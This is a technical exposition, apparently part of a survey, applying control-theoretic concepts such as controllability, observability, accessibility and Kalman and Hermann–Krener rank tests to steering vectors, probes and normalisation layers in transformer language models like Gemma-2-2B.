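If a researcher may add any vector to the residual stream at the last position (B = I), controllability there is trivial. To reach a target d at the next layer, the researcher computes the unmodified layer's output F_l(x(l)) and adds the difference, u(l) = d − F_l(x(l)). For example, if a layer would have produced (5, 3) and the target is (0, 7), the vector to add is (−5, 4). This takes one step from any starting state, even if the layer is nonlinear or has random weights, so controllability in this set-up comes from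 the researcher's access rather than from any property of the model.

The same is true of observability when the observer can record the whole residual vector, because C is then the identity. Prompting also has a trivial case, in which the controller may write the model's answer and can therefore obtain any answer. *What's the Magic Word?* explicitly disregards solutions in which the input overrides the model in this way.

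When the additions are unrestricted, it is useful to ask how large they have to be. Skifstad and colleagues set B to the identity and choose the added vectors with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory. It minimises a weighted sum, over all layers, of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the input. The model's own layers determine how much a vector added early contributes to later layers.

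Enlarging the state can make a controllable system uncontrollable, even if the intervention stays the same. For example, suppose the state is the residual vectors at all positions of a 1,000-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B. A researcher who can add any vector at the last position controls 2,304 of the 2.3 million coordinates. This does not affect the other 999 vectors, because no earlier position attends to the last one. The full state is therefore uncontrollable, although the last position on its own is trivially controllable.

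Moving the intervention to the first position lets its effects spread to every later position through attention. But the researcher still chooses only 59,904 numbers (2,304 at each of 26 layers), so to first order the reachable states span at most 2.6% of the state's dimensions.

The key–value cache is uncontrollable for a different reason. In ordinary generation, new tokens add entries to the cache but do not change existing ones. If two caches differ in their first entry, no later token or steering vector can turn one into the other. That would require editing the stored entries. A text that only grows has the same property, since nothing appended to "the cat" will turn it into "a dog". *What's the Magic Word?* uses such a text as its state and defines controllability for the outputs.

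### One steering direction per layer

Most steering is far more restricted than adding any vector. Suppose the researcher has one fixed direction r_l for each layer and may choose only the strength α_l. If we linearise the forward pass around an unsteered run, the change in the last position's residual vector after L layers is

δx(L) = Σ α_l Φ(L, l+1) r_l

where l runs from 0 to L − 1, and Φ(L, l+1) is the product of the Jacobians of the layers that come after the addition. The formula is a weighted sum of L vectors, with the strengths as weights. The linearised reachable set therefore has at most L dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B this means at most 26 out of 2,304, or 1.1%.

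This limit holds for any choice of directions. It also holds for the full nonlinear system, because the exact reachable set is the image of 26 numbers under a smooth function, so it may be curved but has zero volume in a space of 2,304 dimensions. To get past the limit, the researcher needs at least 89 independent directions at every layer, since 88 give only 2,288 strengths. Even then, the linearised system may not reach every state, because some of the transported vectors may be weighted sums of others.

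The steering method of Skifstad and colleagues is a good example, because its formal model allows any vector while the controller itself uses one direction per layer. For a feature direction v_l, the controller adds

u(l) = (λ μ_l − v_l · x(l)) K_l v_l

The number μ_l is the distance between the average activations for the two contrasting sets of prompts. The linear quadratic regulator computes the matrix K_l before the run, so the direction K_l v_l is fixed and feedback from the current activation sets only the strength. All the targets depend on a single setting λ, so for a given prompt, feature and set of cost weights, the states this controller can produce by varying λ form a curve.

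The limit depends on what counts as time. If a model generates 100 tokens and the researcher can set every strength separately for each token, there are 2,600 strengths, and their number alone no longer rules out full control over the last position's vector. But the state then has to include the cache, which grows by 53,248 numbers with each token, while the researcher gets 26 more strengths.

Steering along a single direction r can still change one feature, because that requires moving only one reading, v · x. A single strength can do this if r has some component along v after the later layers have transformed it. But 26 strengths will usually not be enough to set one feature to a particular value while leaving 2,303 other directions unchanged.

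The dual limit applies to probes. One linear probe at each layer of Gemma-2-2B gives 26 readings per forward pass. In the linearised system, these are 26 equations for the 2,304 unknown coordinates of the starting state, so at least 2,278 dimensions remain undetermined.

### The token context as a shift register

Liu and colleagues write text generation in a form that looks much like the linear state-space model:

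x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t)

y(t) = φ(x(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

The state x(t) is the window of the last c tokens, each represented by a vector. The function φ is the trained network, y(t) is the activation vector it computes, and π turns this vector into the next token. The matrix A and the vector b act as a shift register, in which A moves every token forward one place and drops the oldest, and b puts the new token in the free place at the end. If c is 3, the window (the, cat, sat) and the input "on" give (cat, sat, on).

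Kalman's test is easy to apply. For c = 3, with I the identity matrix for one token's vector, the blocks of the controllability matrix are

b = (0, 0, I), Ab = (0, I, 0), A²b = (I, 0, 0)

each read as a column. Side by side they form an identity matrix with its blocks in reverse order, which has full rank. Liu and colleagues describe the system as being in "controllable canonical form", a standard arrangement in which controllability is obvious from the matrices. They also note that A is nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero. Here A³ = 0, because three steps push the whole original window out.

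The network φ appears in neither A nor b, so the rank test gives the same result for a frontier model and for one with random weights. The result shows that someone who can enter c tokens can fill a window of c tokens. It doesn't show whether any text produces a given pattern of activations, because that depends on φ. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this state, which they call "just a copy of the data", and suggest that the term "mental state" fits the activations better. Their theorems on observability use the same set-up.

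Controllability stops being automatic when the model writes part of the window. In the conversational version by Soatto and colleagues, user and model each add one token per round:

x_(C−1)(k+1) = f(x(k))

x_C(k+1) = u(k)

Here C is the length of the window, f is the model without sampling noise, and all other tokens move forward two places. The user can no longer fill the window alone, because f produces every second token. Whether the user can obtain a chosen text depends on which tokens the user can lead the model to produce, and the controllability conditions that Soatto and colleagues derive apply to f.

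### Weights as controls

A large part of the literature on control theory and deep learning treats the weights as inputs. Tabuada and Gharesifard study residual networks in the limit of many thin layers, where the activations follow the differential equation

dx/dt = s(t) Σ(W(t) x(t) + b(t))

The function Σ applies the same nonlinearity to every coordinate. The control consists of the number s, the matrix W and the vector b. In this model, choosing the control over the whole run means choosing every layer's weights.

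A single starting point is easy to steer in this way. With W = 0 and a suitable b, Σ(b) is a constant vector, and the activations move in a straight line at constant speed. Training is harder because the same weights have to work for every example. Tabuada and Gharesifard therefore place one copy of the system side by side for each training example. All the copies obey the same equation and receive the same input, so they differ only in where they start.

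In *Control on the Manifolds of Mappings*, Agrachev and Sarychev (2020) define the corresponding property for a general class of control systems. A system has finite ensemble controllability if, for any number N and any two lists of N distinct points, one control takes every point in the first list to its counterpart in the second. Their sufficient condition applies in more than one dimension. On a line, two solutions of the same differential equation can never pass each other, so no control can make two points swap places. They also note that more points require more complex controls.

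Results of this kind help explain why deep networks can fit so many functions. Tabuada and Gharesifard show that the copies are controllable for suitable nonlinearities, including the hyperbolic tangent, if the starting points are diverse enough. They use this to prove that deep enough networks can approximate any continuous function from n numbers to n numbers on a closed, bounded region. Their 2020 paper gives n + 1 neurons per layer as a sufficient width. The current version of the theorem, as Rodríguez Abella and colleagues state it, gives 2 max{n₁, o} + 1 for n₁ inputs and o outputs, which is 2n + 1 when both equal n.

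These theorems concern what training can express. After training, the weights are constants and the equation has no inputs left. A network with s = 0 in every layer belongs to the family that the theorems cover, but its activations never change from their starting values. If a researcher may add any vector to those activations, they become trivially controllable, but this result does not depend on the theorems.

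Tabuada and Gharesifard contrast their work with a 1999 paper by Sontag and Qiao on recurrent networks, in which the weights are constant and an external signal drives the neurons. They say that the two setups lead to "two very different technical problems". Steering a trained language model belongs with Sontag and Qiao's problem, since the weights stay fixed and the input comes from outside the network.

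## Testing the two properties in nonlinear networks

The reachable set of a nonlinear system can be curved or one-sided, so it can have the full dimension of the state space and still leave out many states. Control theorists therefore also use a weaker property than controllability, called accessibility. A system is accessible from a starting state if the set of states reachable from there contains a ball, however small. The system is accessible if this is true for every starting state.

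Controllability implies accessibility, but an accessible system need not be controllable, as *An accessibility condition for discrete-time linear systems on Lie groups* (2024) notes. The two properties are equivalent for the linear state-space model because its set of reachable states is a flat space, and a flat space that contains a ball is the whole space. *Kalman's controllability rank condition* (Sontag, 1991) reviews how Kalman's test extends to nonlinear systems. The extended test checks for accessibility in both continuous and discrete time.

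### Two small systems

Consider a system with two state coordinates and one input:

x_1(k+1) = u(k)

x_2(k+1) = x_2(k) + x_1(k)³

Near zero the cube is negligible. The linearisation at zero has an A with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and B is (1, 0). Then AB is zero and Kalman's matrix has rank one, which suggests that the input cannot affect x_2. But after two steps of the actual system,

x_1(2) = u(1)

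x_2(2) = x_2(0) + x_1(0)³ + u(0)³

Every real number has a cube root, so two inputs can take any state to any other. For example, the inputs 2 and then 4 take the system from zero to (4, 8). The system is controllable even though its linearisation fails the rank test. The failed test does reflect a difficulty, because small changes in x_2 need disproportionately large inputs. Raising x_2 by 0.001 takes an input of 0.1, and raising it by 0.000001 still takes 0.01.

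Replacing the cube with a square leaves the linearisation at zero unchanged, but x_2(2) becomes x_2(0) + x_1(0)² + u(0)². From zero, the system can reach every state with x_2 ≥ 0 in two steps. This half-plane contains an open region, as does the set reachable from any other state, so the system is accessible. It is not controllable, because no input sequence can lower x_2.

### The Jacobian of the final state

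A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which leads to a direct test for accessibility. Suppose that each layer maps the state x(l) to

x(l+1) = F_l(x(l)) + B_l u(l)

for l from 0 to L − 1. For a given starting state, the final state x(L) is a function of all the inputs u(0), …, u(L−1) together. The Jacobian of this function is

J = [Φ(L, 1)B_0, Φ(L, 2)B_1, …, Φ(L, L)B_(L−1)]

where Φ(L, l+1) is again the product of the later layers' Jacobians, now evaluated on the run that the inputs produce. If every layer is the same linear map, J is Kalman's matrix with its blocks in reverse order. The product JJᵀ is the controllability Gramian of the linearised run.

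Suppose that J has rank n, the number of coordinates of the final state, for at least one choice of inputs. Then n of its columns are linearly independent. If we hold the inputs for the other columns fixed, then by the inverse function theorem, small changes in the remaining n inputs can take the final state to every point of a small ball around x(L), so the reachable set contains an open region.

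If J has rank below n for every choice of inputs, the reachable set after L layers has measure zero (no volume). This follows from Sard's theorem, which applies if the map from the inputs to the state after L layers has continuous derivatives up to order m − n + 1, where m ≥ n is the total number of input numbers.

In the two small systems, the determinant of J after two steps is −3u(0)² for the cube and −2u(0) for the square. Both are zero only when u(0) = 0. Linearising at zero therefore uses one of the few runs on which the test fails.

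Finding a better run is easy if the layers are analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point. The rank of J is then at its maximum for all inputs outside a set of measure zero, so randomly chosen inputs give the maximum rank with probability one. The hyperbolic tangent, the softmax and SiLU are all analytic. SiLU is the function x/(1 + e^(−x)), which many language models use in their MLPs.

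Full rank does not show how large the open region is. In the squared system, an input of u(0) = 1 takes x_2 from zero to one. The linearisation around this run has full rank and predicts that other inputs can lower x_2 by any amount, but they can lower it by at most one. The test also assumes that inputs can vary continuously, whereas prompt tokens are discrete.

For steering, the test agrees with the earlier counts. J has full rank if the researcher can add any vector at the last layer, but if they can steer along only one direction per layer in Gemma-2-2B, J has only 26 columns, so its rank is at most 26.

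### Distinguishing states by their outputs

Observability also has a local and a global version. A system is locally observable at a state if the outputs distinguish that state from all sufficiently close ones. It is globally observable if the outputs distinguish any two different states.

Suppose the state is a single number with x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and the output is y = x². At x = 3 the slope of the output is 6, so any small change in the state changes the output. But without an input, the states 3 and −3 both give 9 at every step. An input of 1 distinguishes them, because the next outputs are 16 and 4. In a linear system, the choice of inputs doesn't affect which states can be told apart, but here it does.

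If the reading is instead y = x³, its slope is zero at x = 0, so a rank test fails there, but the cube root still recovers every state from a single reading. As with the cubic system above, the failure reflects a loss of precision, since near zero an error of 0.001 in the reading can cause an error of 0.1 in the recovered state.

If depth is the time variable, the logits are available only after the last layer. Kalman's observability matrix has one block of rows for each reading, so only its last block, CΦ(L, l), is left. In a nonlinear network, let G_l be the function that maps the state at layer l to the logits:

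G_l = g ∘ F_(L−1) ∘ … ∘ F_l

In an unmodified forward pass, the state at layer l is observable exactly when G_l is injective, which means that it never maps two different states to the same logits. If the Jacobian of G_l at some state has linearly independent columns, G_l is injective near that state. Observing only the logits is like observing only the final position of the car on a straight road, which is not enough to determine both its starting position and its starting velocity.

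If a later layer maps two states to the same vector, nothing after it can separate them. Adding a vector can help distinguish the states only if it is added before that layer.

The number of outputs also matters, because no continuous function from n numbers to fewer than n numbers is injective. For a 1,000-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the residual vectors at each layer have 2.3 million coordinates in total, about nine times the number of next-token logits, so the logits cannot determine all the vectors at once, whatever the weights are.

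### Lie algebras and the Hermann–Krener conditions

The classical tests for nonlinear systems apply in continuous time. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, consider systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x, u), y = g(x)

They assume that f and g have derivatives of every order and that a solution exists for all time under every bounded input. The first assumption is mainly for convenience, so that they don't have to count derivatives in each proof.

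Each constant input u defines a vector field, which assigns a velocity f(x, u) to every state x. The Lie bracket of two vector fields h_1 and h_2 is a third one:

[h_1, h_2] = (∂h_2/∂x) h_1 − (∂h_1/∂x) h_2

If the state follows h_1 for a short time, then h_2, then h_1 backwards and finally h_2 backwards, it does not quite return to where it started. To leading order, the gap points along the bracket. Parallel parking works similarly, because alternating steering and driving moves a car sideways, which neither does alone.

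The system's Lie algebra consists of all vector fields built from the f(·, u) with repeated brackets and weighted sums. The controllability rank condition holds at x if these fields span all n dimensions there.

The squared system has a continuous-time counterpart, dx_1/dt = u and dx_2/dt = x_1². Subtracting the field for u = 0 from the field for u = 1 gives (1, 0). Its bracket with (0, x_1²) is (0, 2x_1), and a second bracket with (1, 0) gives (0, 2). Since (1, 0) and (0, 2) span the plane, the rank condition holds at every state, even though x_2 can never decrease.

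The condition does imply local weak controllability. "Weak" means that parts of the path between two states may run the system backwards in time, and "local" means that the path between nearby states can stay nearby. Hermann and Krener show that this property is equivalent to a local form of accessibility, in which the states reachable without leaving a given neighbourhood contain an open region.

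Conversely, if a system is locally weakly controllable, the rank condition holds at least on an open and dense set of states, and it holds everywhere if the system is analytic. For a linear system, the bracket of the field Ax with a column b of B is −Ab, and the next bracket gives A²b, so the rank condition becomes Kalman's and also establishes controllability. The rank condition also establishes controllability for nonlinear systems in which another input can reverse any motion, such as a car being parked, because no path then needs to run backwards in time.

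The observability condition uses Lie derivatives. The Lie derivative of a function φ along a field h is (∂φ/∂x)h, the rate at which φ changes when the state follows h. The condition holds at a state x if the gradients of the outputs and of all their repeated Lie derivatives along the fields f(·, u) span n dimensions there. Runs that stay close to x are then enough to distinguish it from all nearby states. For a linear system the gradients are the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on, so the condition is again Kalman's test.

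Hermann and Krener give a simple example in which both rank conditions hold at every state but the system is not globally observable. The system is dx/dt = u with outputs cos x and sin x, and no experiment can distinguish x from x + 2π.

*Formulation and Learning Of The Forecasting Problem* (Calvello, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) applies a special case of the observability condition to the Lorenz model, a chaotic system with variables x, y and z. If x is the only output, the condition holds wherever x is not zero. If z is the only output, the states (x, y, z) and (−x, −y, z) always produce identical outputs. The rank condition still holds at almost every state, so it does not rule out such pairs.

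Global guarantees usually need a global assumption. In *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026) prove that certain recurrent networks can estimate the state of a physical system from measurements. They assume that the measurements and a finite number of their time derivatives uniquely determine that state. Their result concerns the physical system and does not establish that the network's own activations are observable.

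The Lie-algebra condition does not apply directly to layers, because the brackets depend on following a field for an arbitrarily short time and then reversing it. A layer acts once, by a fixed amount, and may not have an inverse. *On the finiteness of accessibility test for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2019) distinguishes forward accessibility, which concerns the states that can be reached from a given state, from backward accessibility, which concerns the states from which the given state can be reached. In linear systems, the variants of accessibility are equivalent.

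In a paper on discrete-time systems, Albertini and Sontag describe as a basic open question when the ability to connect states by a mixture of forward and backward steps guarantees accessibility by forward steps alone. They prove that it does for analytic systems in several cases, including when the state space is compact (closed and bounded). Work on tests for the discrete-time case continues, for instance in Bartosiewicz, Kaldmae and colleagues (2025), *Algebraic Conditions for Accessibility of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*. For a stack of known depth, we can use the Jacobian of the final state without answering this question.

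### Theorems for recurrent networks

Much stronger results exist for recurrent networks that use the same weights at every step. In discrete time the standard model is

x(t+1) = σ(A x(t) + B u(t)), y(t) = C x(t)

where σ applies one nonlinear function to each coordinate. In continuous time, σ(Ax + Bu) gives dx/dt instead of the next state. Several of the theorems need the same condition on B, which is that no row is zero and no two rows are equal or opposite. With a single input, this means that the input reaches every neuron, with weights of different absolute values.

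Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, characterise observability in both discrete and continuous time. Besides the condition on B, they require an independence property of σ. For any list of pairs (b_i, β_i) with nonzero b_i, in which no pair equals another or its negative, the functions σ(b_i u + β_i) and the constant 1 must be linearly independent. The network is then observable if and only if

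- no nonzero vector v has both Av = 0 and Cv = 0, and
- no nonempty group of neurons is invisible to C and sends its activity only to neurons within the group.

In a linear system, any direction in the state space can be hidden from the output, but in these networks only groups of whole neurons matter, because σ acts on each neuron separately and breaks up other combinations. A network is therefore observable whenever the pair (A, C) passes Kalman's test, but it can also be observable when the pair fails. For example, with A equal to the 2 × 2 identity and C = (1, 1), the output of a linear system never reveals the difference between its two coordinates, but a tanh network with the same A and C and with B = (1, 2) is observable. The states (1, −1) and (0, 0) both give an output of 0 at first and would keep doing so without an input, but an input of −1 gives next outputs of −0.995 and −1.726,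 respectively.

Without an input, a network can be unobservable even though (A, C) passes Kalman's test. Albertini and Dai Pra construct such networks, with B = 0, in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, their survey of these results. In one network of this kind, σ = tanh, A is diag(1.0986, 1.3733) and C is (0.8, −0.5). Up to rounding, the state (0.5, 0.8) maps to itself and gives an output of 0 forever, just as the zero state does.

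For accessibility in discrete time, Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Forward Accessibility for Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that the network is accessible if and only if

rank [A, B] = n

They differentiate the final state with respect to all the inputs, as in the Jacobian test above, and show that the resulting matrix has full rank for some input sequence. The theorem requires that the slope of σ is never zero and that B has no zero rows. It also requires that, for each k from 1 to n and for all real numbers a_1, …, a_n, the products of the slopes σ′(a_i + b_i u) over the different groups of k neurons are linearly independent as functions of u, where b_i is the i-th row of B. For tanh, almost every B meets this last condition.

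The condition is weaker than the one for linear systems, which is that [A − λI, B] has rank n for every λ. If A is three times the 2 × 2 identity and B is (1, 2), a linear system starting at zero can move only along one line. In a tanh network with the same matrices, two steps from zero give a J whose determinant is a nonzero factor times

σ′(u(0)) − σ′(2u(0))

This is zero at u(0) = 0 and positive for every other u(0). Because the two neurons saturate at different rates, the input can move the state in a second direction. The network still isn't controllable on the whole plane, because every coordinate of the next state lies between −1 and 1.

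In continuous time the limits of tanh apply to velocities, and the network can go anywhere if it has enough time. Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Complete Controllability of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that it is controllable for every matrix A if B satisfies the row condition. The function σ must be Lipschitz (its slope must be bounded) and odd, and it must stay below a positive limit σ_∞ that it approaches quickly. The last requirement is that for every a and every b > 1,

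(σ_∞ − σ(a + bs)) / (σ_∞ − σ(s)) → 0 as s → ∞

Under these conditions, the available velocities at any state point to both sides of every hyperplane through that state, so the system has no direction in which it can move only one way, unlike the squared system.

Sontag and Qiao, in *Further Results on Controllability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that the row condition is equivalent to a stronger property. It holds exactly when inputs can take the network between any two sufficiently close states without a large detour, around every state. Plain controllability can survive without it. For two neurons that receive the same input, with dx_1/dt = σ(ax_1 + u) and dx_2/dt = σ(bx_2 + u), they find that the network is controllable if and only if a and b differ. (If a = b and the neurons start at the same value, they remain equal forever.)

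Sontag and Qiao also cover networks of the form dx/dt = Aσ(x) + Bu, in which the input enters outside the nonlinearity, as a steering vector does. These networks are controllable if B satisfies the row condition, σ meets the same requirements as before, and [A, B] has rank n.

The table shows which functions meet the requirements on σ. Failing one of them means only that the theorem does not apply.

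| Function | Observability (Albertini and Sontag) | Discrete-time accessibility (Albertini and Dai Pra) | Continuous-time controllability (Sontag and Sussmann) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | Yes | Yes, for almost every B | Yes |
| arctan | Yes | No, with one input and four or more neurons | No, it approaches its limit too slowly |
| SiLU | Yes | No, its slope is zero near −1.28 | No, it is neither odd nor bounded |
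| ReLU, max(0, x) | No | No | No |

### Layers with different weights

All these theorems require the same A, B and C at every step. A group of neurons that sends activity only to itself makes sense as an idea when the same neurons are present at each step. In an MLP, neuron 5 of one layer has no particular relation to neuron 5 of the next, and a group closed under one weight matrix is generally not closed under another.

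The theorems also allow many steps. With one input, the accessibility proof uses as many steps as the network has neurons, and the continuous-time theorem puts no bound on the duration. A pass through Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, while its state has 2,304 coordinates. In *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs*, Tamekue, Chen and Ching (2024) show how much a short run can restrict control in a continuous-time model of brain regions under electrical stimulation. If the stimulation acts directly on some of the regions and stays constant over a short period, the reachable states form, to leading order, a flat space whose dimension is the rank of B.

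The observability theorem, in addition, assumes a reading at every step and an input to every neuron, and an unmodified forward pass provides neither.

One can write a stack of tanh layers as a recurrent network whose state includes all the neurons. The matrix A then contains the weight matrices W_l as blocks that send each layer's activity to the next, and C reads the last layer. If an input also reaches every neuron, as the row condition requires, the theorem applies, and its conditions reduce to every W_l and C having independent columns. But independent columns already make the stack injective, since tanh never maps two different numbers to the same value. The recurrent network's state also differs from the state in a forward pass, because it contains activations from several inputs, each at a different layer.

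### ReLU, changing widths and the cost of the tests

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so a ReLU network doesn't meet the smoothness assumptions of Hermann and Krener or of Sard's theorem. The Jacobian test for accessibility still works, because the network is linear plus a constant on each of finitely many regions of its input space. If the Jacobian has full rank inside at least one region, the reachable set contains an open region. If it is rank-deficient in every region, the reachable set consists of finitely many flat pieces, each with too few dimensions to have volume.

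Testing with random inputs is less reliable for a ReLU network than for an analytic one. Suppose x_1(k+1) = u(k) and x_2(k+1) = x_2(k) + max(0, x_1(k) − 5). After two steps, J has rank two if u(0) is above 5 and rank one if it is below. Someone who tries only inputs between −1 and 1 will wrongly conclude that the input cannot affect x_2.

Injectivity is harder to test. A residual layer with a single ReLU neuron can compute

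x − 2 max(0, x) = −|x|

The residual layer x − 2 max(0, x) has slope 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so its Jacobian has full rank everywhere except at zero. Yet it maps 3 and −3 to the same value, as it does every pair x and −x, however close to zero. A sufficient condition for preventing this is that the part a layer adds to its input changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the change in the input. This layer fails the condition because its added part, −2 max(0, x), changes twice as fast as x when x is positive.

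The observability theorem for recurrent networks also fails for ReLU, because max(0, 2u) equals 2 max(0, u), which violates the independence property. If A is the 2 × 2 identity, B = (1, 2) and C = (2, −1), all the other conditions hold. But if x_2 is twice x_1 at the start, it stays twice x_1 after every input and the output is always 0, so the states (1, 2) and (3, 6) are indistinguishable.

When layers differ in width, the Jacobians are not square, and it no longer makes sense to ask whether every state can reach every other. One can still ask whether the inputs can produce every final state from each starting state, which requires J to have as many independent columns as the final layer has neurons. A narrow layer limits what earlier inputs can contribute. If the widths are 10, 3 and 10, the inputs up to and including the middle layer together contribute at most three dimensions to the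 final state, and inputs at the last layer must provide the other seven. The narrow layer also makes the state before it unobservable from the final output, because no continuous map from ten numbers to three is injective. The residual stream of a transformer avoids both problems as long as depth is the time variable, because its width is constant.

The amount of computation these tests need depends on the state. Suppose a researcher can use 100 directions at each layer to steer the last position in Gemma-2-2B. J then has 2,304 rows and 2,600 columns. Each backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain derivatives, gives one row, so the whole matrix takes 2,304 passes. A single computer can then find its rank in seconds.

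The Jacobian from one layer's state to a later one, taken over all positions of a 1,000-token prompt, has 2.3 million rows and columns. With causal attention, no position affects earlier ones, so the matrix is block-triangular. About half of its blocks are zero, but the rest would still take up about 11 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Checking for full rank requires only the 1,000 diagonal blocks, because the determinant of the matrix is the product of their determinants. Each diagonal block has 2,304 rows and columns and describes how a position's state at the earlier layer affects the same position's state at the later one.

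Rounding errors limit the accuracy of all these computations. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose relative rounding errors can reach about 0.4%, so computing the Jacobian in a more precise format is safer. Even then, rounding errors turn zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) into small nonzero ones. A computed matrix therefore almost always has full rank in the strict sense, and the researcher must choose a threshold below which a singular value counts as zero.

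## What normalisation and attention do to the linear results

The preceding theorems are about recurrent networks without normalisation or attention. In a transformer, these two operations make a layer's response depend on its state in ways that no fixed matrices A, B and C can reproduce. They are still structured enough for us to work out which parts of the linear theory hold.

### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

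RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. If we leave out the learned factors and the small constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero, the root mean square of x is |x|/√d, where |x| is the vector's length. The normalised vector is then

N(x) = √d x / |x|

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes this as a radial projection, which rescales every nonzero vector to lie on the sphere of radius √d without changing its direction.

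The derivative of |x| with respect to x_j is x_j/|x|. By the quotient rule, the derivative of x_i/|x| with respect to x_j is therefore −x_i x_j/|x|³, plus 1/|x| when i = j. Collecting these entries gives the Jacobian

J(x) = (√d/|x|) (I − x xᵀ/|x|²)

The matrix in the second bracket removes the component of a change that lies along x and leaves the rest unchanged, so J has rank d − 1.

For x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and N(x) is about (0.849, 1.131). The rows of J are (0.181, −0.136) and (−0.136, 0.102). The second row is −0.75 times the first, so the rank is one, and multiplying J by (3, 4) gives zero. Lengthening x has no effect even when the change is large. For example, doubling x to (6, 8) leaves the normalised vector unchanged. A change at right angles to x does affect the output. Adding (−0.4, 0.3) to (3, 4) moves the output by (−0.117, 0.079), while J predicts (−0.113, 0.085). According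 to *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026), which calls RMSNorm a "radial filter", the prediction error is proportional to the square of the change's length relative to |x|.

Because of the small constant ε, normalisation removes almost all information about a vector's length, but not quite all. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps ε in the Jacobian of LayerNorm, which multiplies changes along the centred vector by ε/(s + ε) relative to changes in other directions, where s is the variance of the entries. For RMSNorm, the mean square replaces s. The mean square of (3, 4) is 12.5, so with ε = 0.000001 the factor is 0.00000008. Because this is not zero, a strict rank test would report full rank. But the outputs for (3, 4) and (6, 8) differ by only about three parts in a hundred million, far less than the rounding error of bfloat16.

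### Length at the last layer and before it

The model normalises the final residual vector x(L) before applying the unembedding. Multiplying x(L) by any positive number therefore leaves every logit unchanged, so the length of x(L) cannot be observed from the logits, whatever the weights are.

At earlier layers the length does matter, because the residual stream carries the vector forward without normalising it and later sublayers add to it. The same addition turns a longer vector less. For example, the states (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, but if the next sublayer adds (1, 0) to each, they become (4, 4) and (7, 8), and the first has turned further.

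The logits still carry no information about one dimension of the last position's vector at every layer. Suppose a layer adds (1, 0) to every state and is followed by the final normalisation. The states (3, 4), (1, 2) and (0, 1), which differ in length and direction, become (4, 4), (2, 2) and (1, 1), and all three give the same logits. In general, two states at layer l give the same logits if the later layers map them onto the same ray from the origin. The Jacobian of G_l, the map from the state at layer l to the logits, therefore has rank at most d − 1, or 2,303 in Gemma-2-2B.

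The length of x(L) is not observable in an unmodified run, but it becomes observable if a researcher can add a vector to x(L) just before the final normalisation. For example, (4, 4) and (1, 1) point in the same direction, but adding (1, 0) to each gives (5, 4) and (2, 1), which point in different directions.

### The direction that LayerNorm hides

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries before it rescales. Write **1** for the vector whose entries are all one and x_c for x minus its mean. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, gives the Jacobian as

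J(x) = (√d/|x_c|) (I − x_c x_cᵀ/|x_c|²) (I − **1** **1**ᵀ/d)

The Jacobian of LayerNorm has rank d − 2, since subtracting the mean removes the all-ones direction and rescaling removes the direction of the centred vector x_c. In two dimensions the Jacobian is therefore zero. For example, LayerNorm maps (3, 4) and every other vector whose second entry is larger to (−1, 1).

The all-ones direction is hidden far more thoroughly than length because it is the same at every layer. Adding the same number to every coordinate of x(l) doesn't change what any later sublayer computes, because each one subtracts the mean first. The shift stays in the residual stream until the final LayerNorm removes it. Adding a steering vector cannot expose the shift either, because LayerNorm still subtracts it along with the rest of the mean.

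GPT-2 and other models that apply LayerNorm before every sublayer and before the unembedding have a direction in the residual stream, the one with all entries equal, that is controllable but unobservable. Kalman called this part of the state x_a. A steering vector in this direction would change the residual stream but not the text, at any strength. Models with RMSNorm have no such direction.

### Whether the losses add up over depth

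When normalisation is inside the sublayers, a 26-layer network does not lose a dimension at every layer, as it might if each layer removed a different direction. If J is the Jacobian of the normalisation and J_f is the Jacobian of the rest of the sublayer, the whole step has Jacobian I + J_f J. Applying this to x gives x back, because J x = 0. A change along x therefore reaches the next step intact through the identity term.

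In the original arrangement, with normalisation after the addition, the Jacobian is J(I + J_f), so every change passes through the projection. The stream then lies on a sphere after every layer and has at most d − 1 dimensions. The lost dimensions usually do not add up across layers, because a projection reduces the rank further only if the direction it removes lies within the space that the preceding maps can still produce. In the plane, for example, removing the horizontal component leaves a vertical line, and then removing a diagonal component turns the line but does not shrink it to a point.

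Everett multiplied up to 384 projections in 256 dimensions, with the removed direction drifting at random from one to the next. Everett then measured the product's effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one. It equals the width when all singular values are equal. The product kept at least 98% of the full effective rank. In Everett's second test, on randomly initialised networks of feedforward blocks, removing the projection from the Jacobian but keeping the rescaling changed the effective rank by at most 0.4% of the width.

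Networks with normalisation after the addition lost most of their effective rank with depth. Everett attributes this to the size of each sublayer's contribution relative to the identity, which stays constant when normalisation resets the residual stream at every layer. When normalisation sits inside the sublayer, this ratio contains the factor √d/|x| and falls as the stream grows, so deep layers come closer to the identity. That also makes it harder for a single steering vector, added at many layers, to move the state in any direction but the vector's own.

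### Why a fixed steering vector weakens

The factor √d/|x| also determines how strongly a sublayer responds to a steering vector. To first order, adding α r to the stream changes what the next sublayer reads by

(√d/|x|) α r_⊥

where r_⊥ is the component of r at right angles to x. If |x| is 50 at one layer and 500 at another, the same vector has a tenth of the effect at the second. A vector added early suffers too, because it stays in the stream while the rest of the stream grows around it.

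Everett derives the rate of this growth for a network with random weights. Each write is nearly at right angles to the stream, so their squared lengths add, and |x| grows roughly as the square root of depth. In trained GPT-2 Small and Medium, the growth was faster and came mostly in the final blocks. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model it tested, at rates that differed even within one model family.

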